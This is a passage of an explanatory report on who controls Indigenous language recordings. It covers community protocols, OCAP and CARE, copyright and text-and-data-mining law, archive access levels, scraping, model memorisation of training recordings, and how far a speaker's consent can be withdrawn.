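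The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre controls much of the use of palawa kani without owning the language. Its *Policy and Protocol for Use of palawa kani Aboriginal Language* (2019) lets Tasmanian Aboriginal people use the language for their own purposes without permission, and lets anyone use the place names. For other uses, other people must apply in writing and explain the purpose and the audience. The Centre may approve greetings, simple phrases or the names of plants and animals, but it keeps dictionaries within the Aboriginal community. Schools still could not teach palawa kani as a curriculum subject in 2025, according to Aboriginal Education Services' *palawa kani FAQ Sheet* (2025). Reynolds's reason is that Aboriginal people should become competent in the language before the general public gets it, which is an argument for a delay and easier to defend than permanent ownership.

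The general objection to owning a language is that the owner could silence people. During the dispute over Windows in Mapudungun, the linguist Mark Liberman asked whether tribal elders who licensed a language could refuse a licence to someone who wanted to criticise them. PARADISEC's *Sovereignty over languages and land* (2006) replies that in the Australian Indigenous societies its writer knows, nobody questions people's right to speak their parents' language, so the only issue is permission for outsiders. A map-maker can refuse to let a critic reprint a map, and a landowner can keep a critic off the land, so a community should arguably have a similar right over its language.

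The comparison with land is weak, because a trespasser can get in the owner's way, while an outsider who learns Mapudungun doesn't stop anyone else from using it. It also assumes that the community sees its language as property, and Stentor Danielson, another commentator in the same debate, wondered whether most Mapuche did. Yet PARADISEC also points out that a rule against owning languages takes something away from small societies that do regard theirs as intellectual property. Legal scholars have had a similar debate about old songs, designs and stories, and *The Case Against Property Rights in Old Intangible Indigenous Cultural Property* (Karjala and Paterson, 2017) argues against treating them as property.

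Outsiders can do harm with a language even if nobody owns it, by selling false vocabulary books, imposing a spelling, or charging people for lessons made from recordings of their grandmother. A community can fight these harms through honest labelling, a say in official decisions and rights over recordings, without a court declaring that the language has an owner.

### OCAP and CARE

Some Indigenous organisations have written their own data principles that do not depend on copyright. First Nations in Canada developed OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) in the late 1990s, originally for a health survey.

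Ownership means that a First Nation collectively owns information about its people, much as an individual owns personal information. Control covers every stage of a project, from the decision to collect data to what happens to them at the end. Access means that First Nations can see the data about them wherever they are kept, and can decide who else sees them. Possession is physical control of the data, which makes the other three enforceable. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre's hold over its dictionaries shows why possession matters. OCAP also describes Standing Rock's position well, although First Nations did not write it for the Lakota. The Tribe now has access to the 12 recordings and possession of copies, but it does not own the recordings or control what the Consortium does with them.

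The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the four CARE principles in 2019. They focus on the people the data concern and complement the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

| Principle | Its three clauses | What to ask about a speech collection |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Data should support Indigenous development and innovation, improve governance and lead to fair outcomes. | Will the speakers get a tool they want, and a share of any income? |
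| Authority to control | Others should recognise Indigenous peoples' rights in data, give them data they need to govern themselves, and let them govern the data. | Who can refuse a request to train a model? |
| Responsibility | People who work with the data should build respectful relationships, help the community gain skills, and support Indigenous languages and worldviews. | Will local people learn to run the recogniser? |
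| Ethics | Projects should minimise harm, address injustice and plan for future use. | Would a developer in 2050 find the speakers' conditions in the metadata? |

The CARE principles do not require secrecy. *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning* (Moshagen, Antonsen and colleagues, 2024) applies them to Sámi tools that translators, teachers and software companies use under open licences. The paper also discusses the shortcomings of existing licences.

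OCAP and CARE are not laws. A funder or university can require them, and the European linguists who wanted Algonquian data wrote OCAP into their draft agreement, but a developer who signs nothing has no duty to follow them. Canada's 2021 federal act on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples commits the government to bringing federal laws into line with the Declaration, but it did not change who owns a linguist's tapes. UBC Indigenous Initiatives therefore overstates the position when it describes Indigenous data sovereignty as enshrined in Canadian law through the legislation on the Declaration.

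### Article 31 and the WIPO treaty

Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples covers their cultural heritage, their traditional knowledge and the ways they express their culture. It recognises their right to control and develop all of these, and the intellectual property in them. The article's examples include oral traditions and literatures but not languages, which Article 13 covers with a right to use them and pass them on. Article 31(2) requires states to take effective measures, together with Indigenous peoples, to protect the rights in Article 31.

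Article 31 therefore supports a community's claim to a collection of clan stories better than a claim to everyday vocabulary, but courts can't enforce even the stronger claim until the community's government gives it legal force. Janke, Wright and Langford (2026) note in *CultureStrong Platforms* that Canada has passed legislation to implement the Declaration and Australia has not. They expect Australia to pass a separate law on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property within a few years, following a study that began in 2022.

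In May 2024, WIPO's member states adopted a treaty on patents that involve genetic resources and the traditional knowledge associated with them. If an invention depends on a plant or on Indigenous knowledge of that plant, the patent applicant must disclose where the plant came from or which people supplied the knowledge. Applicants who do not know must say so.

The treaty does not require anyone's consent or give the people whose knowledge is used a share of the profits, and it does not apply to earlier patent applications. It also has no rules for songs, stories, languages or recordings, which WIPO's members have discussed separately for more than twenty years without agreeing on a treaty. A company that patented a medicine after reading about it in a transcribed interview might have to name the people who knew of it, but a company that trained a speech recogniser on the same interview would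 have no obligation to them under this treaty.

### Training without the copyright holder's permission

Developers must copy recordings or texts before training a model on them. If the material is under copyright, they need the holder's permission or a legal exception. Some countries have exceptions for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material. A community that does not hold the copyright cannot give or refuse permission in any country, but it has more options in some countries than in others.

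The EU has two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, both from a 2019 directive. Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to mine material for scientific research if they have lawful access to it. Copyright holders cannot opt out, and contracts that forbid such mining are unenforceable. Article 4 allows anyone, including companies, to mine material unless the copyright holder has reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that Article 4 did not excuse this, so the exception has limits even where nobody has opted out.

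A community in the EU can ask a collection's owner to reserve the right to text and data mining, and it can ask an archive to withhold sensitive files. Individual speakers can use their data protection rights. The community cannot make a valid reservation for a dictionary that a university owns, and even the university's reservation would not keep out researchers covered by Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but they need to list only the largest of the websites they scraped, so a small dictionary would seldom appear.

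The United States has no copyright exception for text and data mining. Its courts decide case by case whether copying is fair use, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In February 2025 a judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. That June, a judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion. Two days after that ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had shown too little harm to their market, but he thought that many other authors could win with better evidence. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training AI models on copyrighted work is fair use.

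These rulings suggest that a developer's legal position depends partly on what it builds. A company that copied a Lakota dictionary to sell a rival dictionary would be in much the same position as Ross. One that mixed the dictionary into the training data of a general chatbot would have a much better defence. In either case the Consortium would have to bring the claim, since it holds the copyright. A tribe without copyright can pass laws for its reservation and enforce them in its own court, as Standing Rock is trying to do, but it has little power over a company that copies the files elsewhere.

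Japanese law gives developers more freedom. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act has allowed anyone to use works for data analysis, even commercially, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works themselves. Copyright holders cannot opt out. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm their interests, and government guidance excludes training that aims to reproduce the creative expression of particular works. A Japanese company could probably train a speech recogniser on the Ikema audiobooks without asking anyone, even though the linguists described their recordings as strictly for research. To prevent this, an Ikema community would have to keep the company from getting the files, or have it sign an agreement before it received them.

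Australia has no text and data mining exception and no general fair use defence, and in October 2025 its government ruled out creating an exception for AI training. Copyright holders can therefore refuse training that involves copying in Australia, so a language centre benefits from requiring linguists to assign their rights to it. Without an assignment, the centre depends on the linguist's goodwill. If the material is secret, the centre can also try the breach of confidence argument that succeeded against Mountford's book, but that would not help with a word list.

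New Zealand also has no copyright exception for data mining and allows only fair dealing for limited purposes, such as research or private study. Its Māori language act of 2016 recognises the language as a taonga (treasure) of iwi (tribes) and Māori, but does not give them a right to license it. Māori can take a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates alleged breaches by the Crown of its 1840 treaty with Māori. In 2011 the Tribunal recommended a commission to hear objections from kaitiaki (guardians) to offensive or commercial uses of works rooted in Māori tradition. But most of the Tribunal's recommendations are not binding, and it has no authority over OpenAI.

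Location also limits what copyright holders can do, because a country's copyright law generally applies only to copying that takes place there. A Māori broadcaster usually owns the copyright in programmes it makes, while many communities don't own the copyright in recordings of their language. But if an American company copied those programmes onto servers in the United States, the broadcaster would probably have to sue there and argue about fair use, regardless of New Zealand law.

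## Restricted access in language archives

A community that doesn't own the copyright in a recording can still keep it from a developer if the archive holding the file refuses to release it. Archives handle developers' requests through graded access, a set of levels that determine who may open each file. Archivists designed these levels for listeners and readers, years before developers wanted the files to train models.

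### From deposit to takedown

Suppose a linguist records an elderly man telling two stories. One is about catching eels. The other is about a neighbour who moved a boundary stone and took part of the man's garden. The neighbour's children still farm that land. The linguist deposits both stories with the Endangered Languages Archive (ELAR), which has moved from London to the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities.

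ELAR keeps everything from one event, such as the audio, transcript and translation of a story, in a bundle. Bundles make up a collection, and each collection has a steward, in this case the linguist. ELAR has three access levels. Anyone can open O (open) files, U files require a free account, and S files are for subscribers, who have asked for access and received it. A level can apply to a whole collection, a bundle or a single file.

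The eel story can be open. The boundary story is the sort of recording that Seyfeddinipur, Ameka and colleagues (2019) warn about in *Public access to research data in language documentation*, because a text that supports one group's claim to contested land can do harm in a small community. They add that a transcript identifies people less than a recording does, so an archive can sometimes release the text and hold back the audio. That would not help here, since the harm would come from the words. After talking to the storyteller, the linguist marks the whole bundle S. The title needs care too, because the catalogue is public and "How our neighbour stole the garden" would give the story away.

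*Access and accessibility at ELAR, an archive for endangered languages documentation* (Nathan 2014) describes how people requested restricted recordings when the archive was in London. The applicant wrote a message explaining the request. The depositor read it alongside the applicant's name, institution and stated interest in endangered languages, then approved or refused it, and could explain why. A survey of the messages found that depositors and users also exchanged research questions and suggested meetings. ELAR had a separate access level for members of the speaker community, which a depositor could reserve for a single family. The three current levels include no equivalent, so a depositor would have to admit a speaker's relatives as subscribers, like anyone else.

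The next request might come from a company building a speech recogniser. ELAR's terms allow only non-commercial private research and educational activity, and any other use needs written agreement from the steward and any other rights holders. The terms do not set out grounds for agreeing or refusing. A conscientious linguist would go back to the storyteller or his family first, but the terms do not require it.

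Years later the neighbour's daughter learns that the story is in the archive. She can write to ELAR with the recording's web address, why she objects and why she thinks she is the right person to object. This process is open to more people than the takedown form at OPUS, the library of translated texts, which is for people who own the material. ELAR's staff acknowledge the request, assess it, consult the steward if necessary and reply in writing. If they withdraw the recording, its old address leads where possible to a "tombstone", a record that keeps the citation and adds a note on why the item was removed, so that scholars' links to it still work. The note needs as much care as the title, because explaining that the story accuses a family of theft would repeat the accusation.

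After a takedown, ELAR's staff could probably write to people who had already downloaded a U or S file, because the archive stores data about its users and what they open. They might not have the names of people who downloaded an open file.

### When nobody answers a request

The University of Texas at Austin runs the Archive of the Indigenous Languages of Latin America (AILLA), which requires an account even for its public files. AILLA's *Graded Access Levels* recommends public access for anything that is not sacred, dangerous or embarrassing for the speakers. Depositors who want a restriction must justify it. AILLA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists reasons that include ceremonial language, the wishes of a speaker's family, a restriction by the speech community, an unfinished thesis and a failure to obtain informed consent.

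Level 1 files are public. Level 2 files are closed because somebody is still curating them or because they must stay closed for another reason, and the depositor has to renegotiate the restriction every five years. Level 3 files are under embargo and become public when it ends. To access a Level 4 file, the user writes to a controller, who may be the depositor or somebody else. If the controller does not reply or has left an out-of-date address, the archive's manager decides whether to grant access.

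That last rule deals with a common problem. Archives depend on depositors for contact with speakers, and Seyfeddinipur and colleagues describe older collections whose depositor is no longer available and never named a successor. Without some fallback, restricted recordings would stay closed after the depositor's death, even to the speakers' grandchildren. But a manager in Texas may know nobody in the community, and AILLA's published rules do not oblige the manager to ask anyone there. A depositor can avoid this by naming a community organisation as controller, or as successor in the plan that AILLA requires. Nathan mentions that AILLA also used a password that answered a question only community members could answer, so access did not depend on anyone replying to an email.

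The depositor's authority gets little scrutiny. Under AILLA's licence, depositors state that they have the right to deposit the materials, and having made the recording is enough to claim that right. For public files, the archive assumes that the depositor already has the speakers' permission.

### AI in the archives' terms

PARADISEC, the Australian-run archive of Pacific recordings, covers AI in its *Conditions of Access*. Unless an item states otherwise, a CC BY-NC-SA licence governs the data, which keeps them out of commercial products. Companies that have received access to password-protected data may still use them to develop algorithms, such as those for automatic speech recognition, but "the data themselves cannot be included in models". Users also may not upload data to a web-based system without an assurance that the system will not keep them. For OpenAI, Rev-AI and similar services,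 the upload must go through an API, a direct connection between programs, that explicitly allows for non-storage. PARADISEC credits its paragraph on AI to Brian MacWhinney, who developed it for TalkBank, a collection of recorded conversations.

The rule on uploads is easy to follow. A linguist who wants a rough transcript of an old tape can check a service's storage terms before sending anything, much as the team with the Skagway interviews relied on terms that barred training. The rule on models is harder to apply. Training changes a model's weights and does not normally store files in the model, so whether a developer can build a recogniser from recordings without including them in it is partly a technical question. The rule is also directed at companies, while a university team comes under the general undertaking to use the data for private scholarly research or education. That undertaking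 allows scholarly publication of "analyses or interpretations derived from the data", but it is unclear whether a published speech recogniser counts as one.

The same document has a second problem. A CC BY-NC-SA licence lets anyone share a work for non-commercial purposes, but each PARADISEC user also agrees not to distribute the data to third parties. Users are bound by that agreement, but someone who receives a copy from a careless user, with the licence notice attached, could reasonably believe that sharing it is fine.

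ELAR and AILLA had no AI clause in their general terms of use, but both still restricted developers. ELAR defined "materials" to include anything "derived from or originating in the data received", and forbade users to transfer materials to any other person or equipment without written agreement. Read literally, these terms barred a researcher from training a model on a rented server without such agreement, and from publishing the weights if weights count as derived material. That would be stricter than PARADISEC's clause. But ELAR's drafters were probably thinking of copied discs and edited transcripts, and a court might not apply the definition to model weights.

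AILLA's *Conditions for Use of Archive Resources* forbid all commercial use, as well as derived works made without legal authorisation, such as the rights holder's permission or fair use. Since American courts have accepted some AI training as fair use, a developer could argue that the rule on derived works does not prevent training. The promise not to use the files commercially would still be an obstacle for a company, but a non-commercial project could release a model that companies then adapt. AILLA could close this gap by adding a sentence about AI training.

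The Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS), a government body in Canberra, has a simpler barrier. According to AIATSIS, people who use its online collection agree to view the material but not copy it, and training a model requires a copy. *Kimberley Aboriginal Law and Culture Centre champions Indigenous data rights* (Clark, 2026) reports that the institute's chief executive, Leonard Hill, mentioned AI at its summit in June 2026 and argued that communities should govern data about them wherever the data are held. A month earlier, the institute's main request to the government was for a law on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. AIATSIS's *Towards A New National Cultural Policy* (2026) also asks ministers to consider a separate law protecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander languages, including linguistic resources, but does not mention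 AI. In *AI and Language Data*, the Language Data Commons of Australia (LDaCA) promised to provide general advice during 2026 on using AI with language data.

All these terms depend on someone noticing a breach. ELAR reserves the right to take legal action for the owners in serious cases. AILLA relies on shame and undertakes to publish the names of people who break its conditions and what they did. That is a serious threat to linguists, who need the good opinion of other linguists and of the communities where they work, but it matters much less to a company that trained on thousands of sources and does not publish a list of them.

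### Who may hear a story, and when

Labelling material only as open or closed is too crude for many communities, whose cultural protocols determine who may hear something and when. For example, a song may be restricted to women, one story to a single clan, and another to winter. AIATSIS's *Using the Collection* explains that some material may go only to the appropriate Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people or to those with permission. It also warns that the site may contain the names and voices of people who have died, which relatives in many Aboriginal communities avoid hearing during a period of mourning.

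Protocols also govern who passes knowledge on. AIATSIS gives the example of a songline, a sequence of songs tied to places, along the Fitzroy River in Western Australia. Nobody had sung it for more than 40 years, and only two Elders who could teach it remained, Rosie Mulligan and Madeline Yanamara. They chose two younger leaders and authorised them to carry the songs on. A recording helps pass on the songs, but playing it does not give a person the authority to sing them.

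Archive access levels do not handle such rules well. AILLA's embargo can last for a speaker's lifetime, after which the file becomes public. That suits a storyteller who worries about embarrassment, but a mourning family would want a file that closes when the speaker dies and reopens later.

Mukurtu is free software that communities use to run archives under their own protocols. It came out of work by the American anthropologist Kimberly Christen with Warumungu people in Tennant Creek, in Australia's Northern Territory, and is named after the Warumungu word for a bag that holds sacred things. The people who run a Mukurtu site define each protocol as a list of members, such as the women of the community or one family. They attach one or more protocols to each item and choose whether a viewer must belong to any of them or to all. If an item is under both "women" and a family's protocol, with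 "all" selected, only the women of that family can open it. People in the community decide who is on the lists and so who gets access, a decision that ELAR leaves to a steward. Nathan mentions the web projects of Christen and her partners as moving in the same direction as ELAR's own interface, which showed users in advance which files they could open.

Many recordings are in museums and libraries that do not use Mukurtu. For these, Christen and the legal scholar Jane Anderson set up Local Contexts, which offers Traditional Knowledge Labels. A label is a small symbol with text that the community writes, and the institution shows it in the catalogue. Labels can mark material as restricted to women or to men, seasonal, sacred, for community use only, or for non-commercial use. The Library of Congress shows such labels on 1890 wax-cylinder recordings of Passamaquoddy people in Maine. One marks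 the material as not for sale.

A label does not block access to a file and is not a licence, so ignoring one does not in itself break the law. Labels mainly help teachers, librarians and visitors who would follow a rule if they knew about it, and much misuse does come from ignorance. A crawler that saves an audio file without its catalogue page loses the label. Mowbray, Lixinski and colleagues (2025), an Australian team studying how museums and archives can protect First Nations material from generative AI, describe the result as cultural expressions without their context and protocols. A developer who wanted to respect labels could filter out labelled items before training with little effort. But a label that allows a story to be told only in winter cannot sensibly be applied to a model already trained on it, because people use the model all year.

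### The argument over openness

In a 1998 article, Himmelmann argued for access on scientific grounds. He said that researchers normally let others examine their primary data, and that readers have to take the linguist's word for a grammar nobody can check against recordings. He also thought that compilers should leave out gossip and other harmful material, even when the people recorded did not foresee the harm. Later linguists have disagreed about how much openness this implies. Sonja Riesberg, quoted in Roncero's *Assessing access level as a quality criterion* (2023), points out that checking other people's claims was not one of Himmelmann's main concerns.

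By 2019 the pressure on archives came from funders, many of which wanted publicly funded data to be open. The Berlin Declaration, one of the Open Access movement's founding statements, asks authors to grant every user an irrevocable worldwide right to copy a work. Seyfeddinipur and colleagues, a group of 30 that included staff of ELAR, AILLA and PARADISEC, argued that full Open Access is too permissive for recordings of people's lives. They preferred what they called public access, in which anyone can use the material after registering and accepting conditions, such as a ban on commercial use.

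Within that limit, they leaned towards openness. They thought depositors should justify any restriction and, where the community does not object, give it an end date. Recordings made before current consent practice should be public by default unless there are legal or sensitivity concerns, with a promise to take down anything that someone complains about. Their strongest reason was that linguists can easily use "community sensitivity" as an excuse for keeping recordings that the community would like back. However, they had also seen that allowing restrictions brought in material that would otherwise have been lost, and some researchers reported that people who first asked for closure later became willing to open their recordings.

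David Nathan, who ran ELAR in its early years, thinks the push for openness wrongly treats recordings of family members like journal articles. The Open Access movement fought publishers who charged the public to read research that the public had paid for. Roncero quotes Nathan as calling the movement's extension to endangered languages "a new form of pseudo-scientific colonialism", but takes a more moderate view. Roncero objects to how linguists judge one another's collections. Some reviewers count only the files they can open, so a depositor with many restricted files looks lazy or secretive, gets fewer citations and may have a harder time finding a job.

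Roncero argues that this punishes linguists for doing what they have been told to do. Funders ask for natural speech of every kind, including private talk, from every sort of speaker. Some of the people Roncero recorded agreed to take part only if the material stayed off YouTube and out of unrestricted archives, or if the linguist recorded only their voices. A linguist who wants a good review could leave such people out or ignore their conditions. Roncero proposes review criteria that do not penalize depositors who had good reason to restrict access. Restricted files are also more available to researchers than critics suppose, since few people work on any one endangered language and a depositor can easily identify them.

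The two sides are closer than Nathan's phrase suggests. Seyfeddinipur and colleagues accept that a community's wishes override the preference for openness, and Roncero accepts that some linguists hoard data for selfish reasons. They differ over who should have to explain themselves, and the answer may depend on whose interest a restriction protects. A linguist who closes a collection to finish a thesis should have to say when it will open, but it makes little sense to demand this of a clan whose rule about a story has no end date.

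AI strengthens the case for caution most clearly with older recordings. Taking a file down after a complaint is a fair remedy when only a few students are likely to visit, but a crawler can copy the whole site before any of the speakers' descendants have heard of it. AI also makes Roncero's point about incentives more pressing, because reviewers who favor unrestricted files reward the files that are easiest to scrape. Registration loses some of its appeal to people who believe in full openness, but it becomes much more useful as protection.

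### Scrapers and backlogs

In April 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, which studies digital collections in galleries, libraries, archives and museums, surveyed institutions about automated visitors to their collections. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, reports that 39 of the 43 that replied had seen a recent rise in traffic. Twenty-seven blamed programs gathering data to train AI, and another seven thought such programs might be contributing. Institutions with a problem were more likely to answer, so the survey does not show how common the problem is. Many staff discovered the traffic only when it took their collections offline. Some programs hid their origin, and the programs did not seem to behave differently depending on a collection's licence.

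A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should not visit, but crawlers can ignore it, and the survey's respondents found it ineffective against the swarms. Many used firewalls that block visitors by internet address, country or the name their software gives. Some of these worked, but few of the staff expected them to keep working. KB, the national library of the Netherlands, has restricted commercial AI crawlers' access to its collections. Blocking by country is risky for a language archive because it could also shut out the language's speakers.

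Respondents to the survey were reluctant to put collections behind a login, partly because it would deter welcome visitors and contradict their aim of making collections easy to reach. Language archives accepted this drawback long ago. Nathan conceded that registration at ELAR limited spontaneous visits but thought it worthwhile, because depositors and speakers would trust an archive that knew who its users were. Registration now also keeps out simple crawlers, though not a determined developer who opens an account and downloads the files by script. ELAR's O level lacks this protection, so a depositor who chooses it for the eel story should assume that crawlers will copy it. Archives built to be read online have less protection. *Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026), which discusses the Digital Archive of Indigenous Language Persistence, treats extraction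 for language models as a problem for all digital archives.

Closed archives can also delay communities' access to their own material. AIATSIS told the government in 2026 that it had too few specialist staff and had backlogs in digitising recordings, clearing copyright and deciding who has cultural authority over them. Unclear law made its staff cautious, which added to the delays. The people waiting are mostly Indigenous communities who want their material for language programmes. After bushfires destroyed the Mogo Local Aboriginal Land Council's building in New South Wales in 2019–20, collections held elsewhere, including at AIATSIS, were among the only remaining sources of the community's historical and language records.

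Even without a backlog, speakers may never ask for access. Seyfeddinipur and colleagues list common obstacles, including a catalogue in a foreign language, a poor internet connection and not knowing that the recordings exist. They suggest translating the catalogue, publicising it through schools and local offices, and setting up a computer in the village as a local archive where people have no internet. Keeping this local copy offline would also prevent web crawlers from reaching it.

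## What control remains once a model has been trained

Keeping a recording offline stops crawlers from copying it but doesn't affect a model already trained on it. Suppose a company trained a speech recogniser on the story about the boundary stone before the neighbour's daughter complained to ELAR. The archive can withdraw the recording, leave a tombstone page in its place and write to the people who downloaded it. The recogniser will still work as well as before, because it needs only its weights. The company can copy those weights onto a million phones whose owners never accepted ELAR's conditions.

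### What the weights keep

A model's weights mostly store what its training clips have in common, such as which sounds go with which letters. A large model cannot keep much else. Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio would fill about 78,000 gigabytes uncompressed, while the weights of its largest version take up about three gigabytes. An hour of Nguna speech fills only a tenth of a gigabyte, so a model would have room to memorize almost all of a collection that small.

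*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as encoding particular training sequences in a model's weights, so that the model gives them a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce those sequences. A common test takes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50. What might be extracted depends on the kind of model. A language model can repeat sentences from a story and a speech synthesiser can imitate the speaker's voice, but a speech recogniser only outputs text.

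A model is more likely to memorise recordings that it sees repeatedly in training. A model with only one hour of speech goes over the same clips again and again, and eventually it can reduce its errors on them only by remembering them, whereas a model with thousands of hours can improve for a long time by learning general patterns. In one of *WaxalNet*'s comparisons, recognisers for single African languages went through their recordings 10 to 70 times, while a model for all 19 languages, trained for the same number of steps, went through the pooled recordings about once. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gave a multilingual language model half of each of 965 training documents and found that on average it did not reproduce the rest. The model came closer to doing so with a long Estonian medical text that appeared at least five times in the training data, which also included it in translation.

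Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Path*, measured memorisation in multilingual models across 95 languages. They gave the models the start of a training passage and counted how often they produced the next 15 tokens exactly. The rates ranged from 0.02% to 1.56%, with the highest in a model of 13 billion weights. Many low-resource languages had lower rates than languages with plenty of text. But among languages that a model treated as similar, those with less training text tended to show more memorisation. This link was weak for exact copying and stronger for a measure based on the probabilities the model assigned.

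Most developers use a small collection to fine-tune a model, which Luo and colleagues did not do. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) tested fine-tuning on models that write software. After a single pass, a model could complete 55% of the test samples, and the share grew with each further pass. Some of these completions were easy to guess. One model could already complete 120 of 917 samples before any fine-tuning, and 107 of those were software licences, which programmers copy widely. A clan story has no such copies, so a model that could reproduce one would almost certainly have memorised it.

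Experiments have also found traces of training recordings in speech models. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) added artificial clips, sped up to four times normal speed, to a speech recogniser's training data, and found traces even of clips that appeared only once. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech synthesisers on English recordings of some people and left others out. To check a speaker, they gave the synthesiser a few clips of that person with transcripts, asked it to read the transcripts in the same voice, and measured how closely the result resembled the original. The match was closer for people in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored between 0.84 and nearly 1 at telling the two groups apart.

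Cai and colleagues tested whether they could tell whose voices had been used to train a speech synthesiser. For one synthesiser, seven to nine clips of a person were enough to identify about 95% of the speakers in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. A family who suspect a company of using a grandmother's voice could use this test, since it needs only access to the synthesiser. The researchers could also often identify individual recordings. Recordings with few pauses were easier to detect than those that were mostly silence, and clips over five seconds were easier than clips under two. A recorded story is therefore probably easier to detect than a word list.

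Developers can reduce these traces. Cai and colleagues made their test little better than guessing by using differential privacy, which limits how much any one clip can change the weights and adds random noise. This usually makes the synthetic speech worse. *Apertus* (2025) left some tokens out of the training calculation for a multilingual language model. Exact copying then stayed at the baseline however often a passage appeared, although some of the low scores came from poor, repetitive output. Pooling the 19 African languages raised word error rate by about one percentage point on average. None of these experiments tested a model fine-tuned on an hour or two of an endangered language, so the risk there remains a reasonable inference.

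### Four uses of the same material

"Using AI" on a recording or a grammar can mean four things, which leave very different things behind.

| Use | What the developer or linguist does | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Mixes the material into a huge collection and trains a new model on all of it | Weights of a general model, which the developer can rarely afford to train again |
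| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further on the material, often many times over | New weights adapted to the language |
| Processing through a service | Sends a file to a company's model, which transcribes or translates it | The transcript or translation, and any copy the company keeps |
| Prompting | Supplies a dictionary, grammar or set of sentences along with a question | The answer, and any copy the company keeps |

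Processing data with a model or putting it in a prompt does not change the model's weights, unless the company later trains on what people send it. A linguist can therefore control these uses through the service's terms, as the team with the Skagway interviews did.

The best-known test of prompting uses Kalamang, a Papuan language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. In 2024 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues published a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), it contains a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. A language model receives some or all of this material in its prompt and must translate other sentences. In the original tests, the best model scored 44.7 out of 100 on translation into English, compared with 51.6 for a person who had learned from the same materials.

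*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) found that almost all of the improvement came from the grammar book's example sentences, which are the words of Kalamang speakers, and very little from its grammatical explanations. This follow-up relied on the "assumption of continued consent of the Kalamang community" and referred to the discussion of consent in the benchmark paper. Continued consent is a good standard, but a team needs to ask the community for it rather than assume it.

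Other teams have since used the same materials in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) built prompts from dictionary entries, example sentences and passages of grammar. *Cartridges* trained a compact file that a model loads instead of reading long documents, and *SIEVE* (2026) used the Kalamang material to update a model's weights. Material first used in a prompt can therefore end up in weights without any further action by the speakers. Consent to "testing language models" might cover both uses, although material is much easier to withdraw from a prompt than from weights.

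Researchers have their own reason for keeping such material out of training data. *SIEVE* does not print examples from the benchmark, partly to avoid leakage, because a test is unfair if the model has already trained on the answers. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) ran a similar test on Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad, using a 373-page grammar from 1981. The team made its own scan of the book, which ensured that the models had not trained on it. Developers can evidently keep a text out of training when a benchmark depends on it, and they could do the same when a community asks.

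### Algorithms and data

A clause in PARADISEC's terms lets companies use its recordings to develop algorithms, for example for speech recognition, but not include the data in models. On one reading, any training counts as inclusion, so a company could use the recordings to compare recognisers or choose settings but would have to discard any weights trained on them. That rule is clear, but it would allow little work on speech recognition, because a modern recogniser consists largely of trained weights.

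On another reading, data are included in a model only if someone could extract them from it. Both halves of the clause then have an effect, and a company could use tests like those above to check its compliance. A recogniser trained on thousands of hours of recordings, each used only once, would probably pass. A synthesiser fine-tuned on one storyteller would fail, and a language model trained on the transcripts fifty times over might well fail too.

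Translation systems for very small languages can be hard to classify as either algorithms or data, because looking up sentences in the training data sometimes works as well as the model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Translation or Recitation?*, looked up the training sentence closest to each test sentence and used its translation as the answer. The score of this method explained 58% of the variation in published results for extremely low-resource languages, while the number of training sentences explained almost none. For Zulu, the lookup did better than the trained systems. This does not prove that the systems copy, because the tests could also have been easy.

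The more permissive reading protects speakers only against leaks. The storyteller's family may object to a company making a product out of his story, whether or not a recogniser could reproduce it. PARADISEC's ban on commercial use helps them more than its distinction between algorithms and data does.

### Four kinds of withdrawal

A consent form that promises a right to withdraw should state what the developer will do if someone withdraws. At a minimum, withdrawal means deleting the file and any backups, as the editors of the Algonquian dictionary demanded. The developer then cannot train on the recording again, but deletion does not change models already trained on it or remove copies that other people hold.

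If the recording is part of a published dataset, the publisher can also leave it out of the next release. But researchers often keep using an old version to compare their results with earlier ones, and an open licence lets them.

The only reliable way to remove a recording's influence is to retrain the model without it and replace the old weights. This is practical for small systems. For one of its two recognisers, *Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck* trained only an adapter, a small set of add-on layers, and left the rest of the model frozen. If a speaker withdrew, the developer could discard the adapter for that language and train another in an hour or less. Pooling languages makes retraining harder, because removing one Ikposo speaker from a recogniser for 19 languages would mean retraining it for all of them. Developers are unlikely to retrain a large foundation model for one person,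 though they could leave that person's recordings out of the next one.

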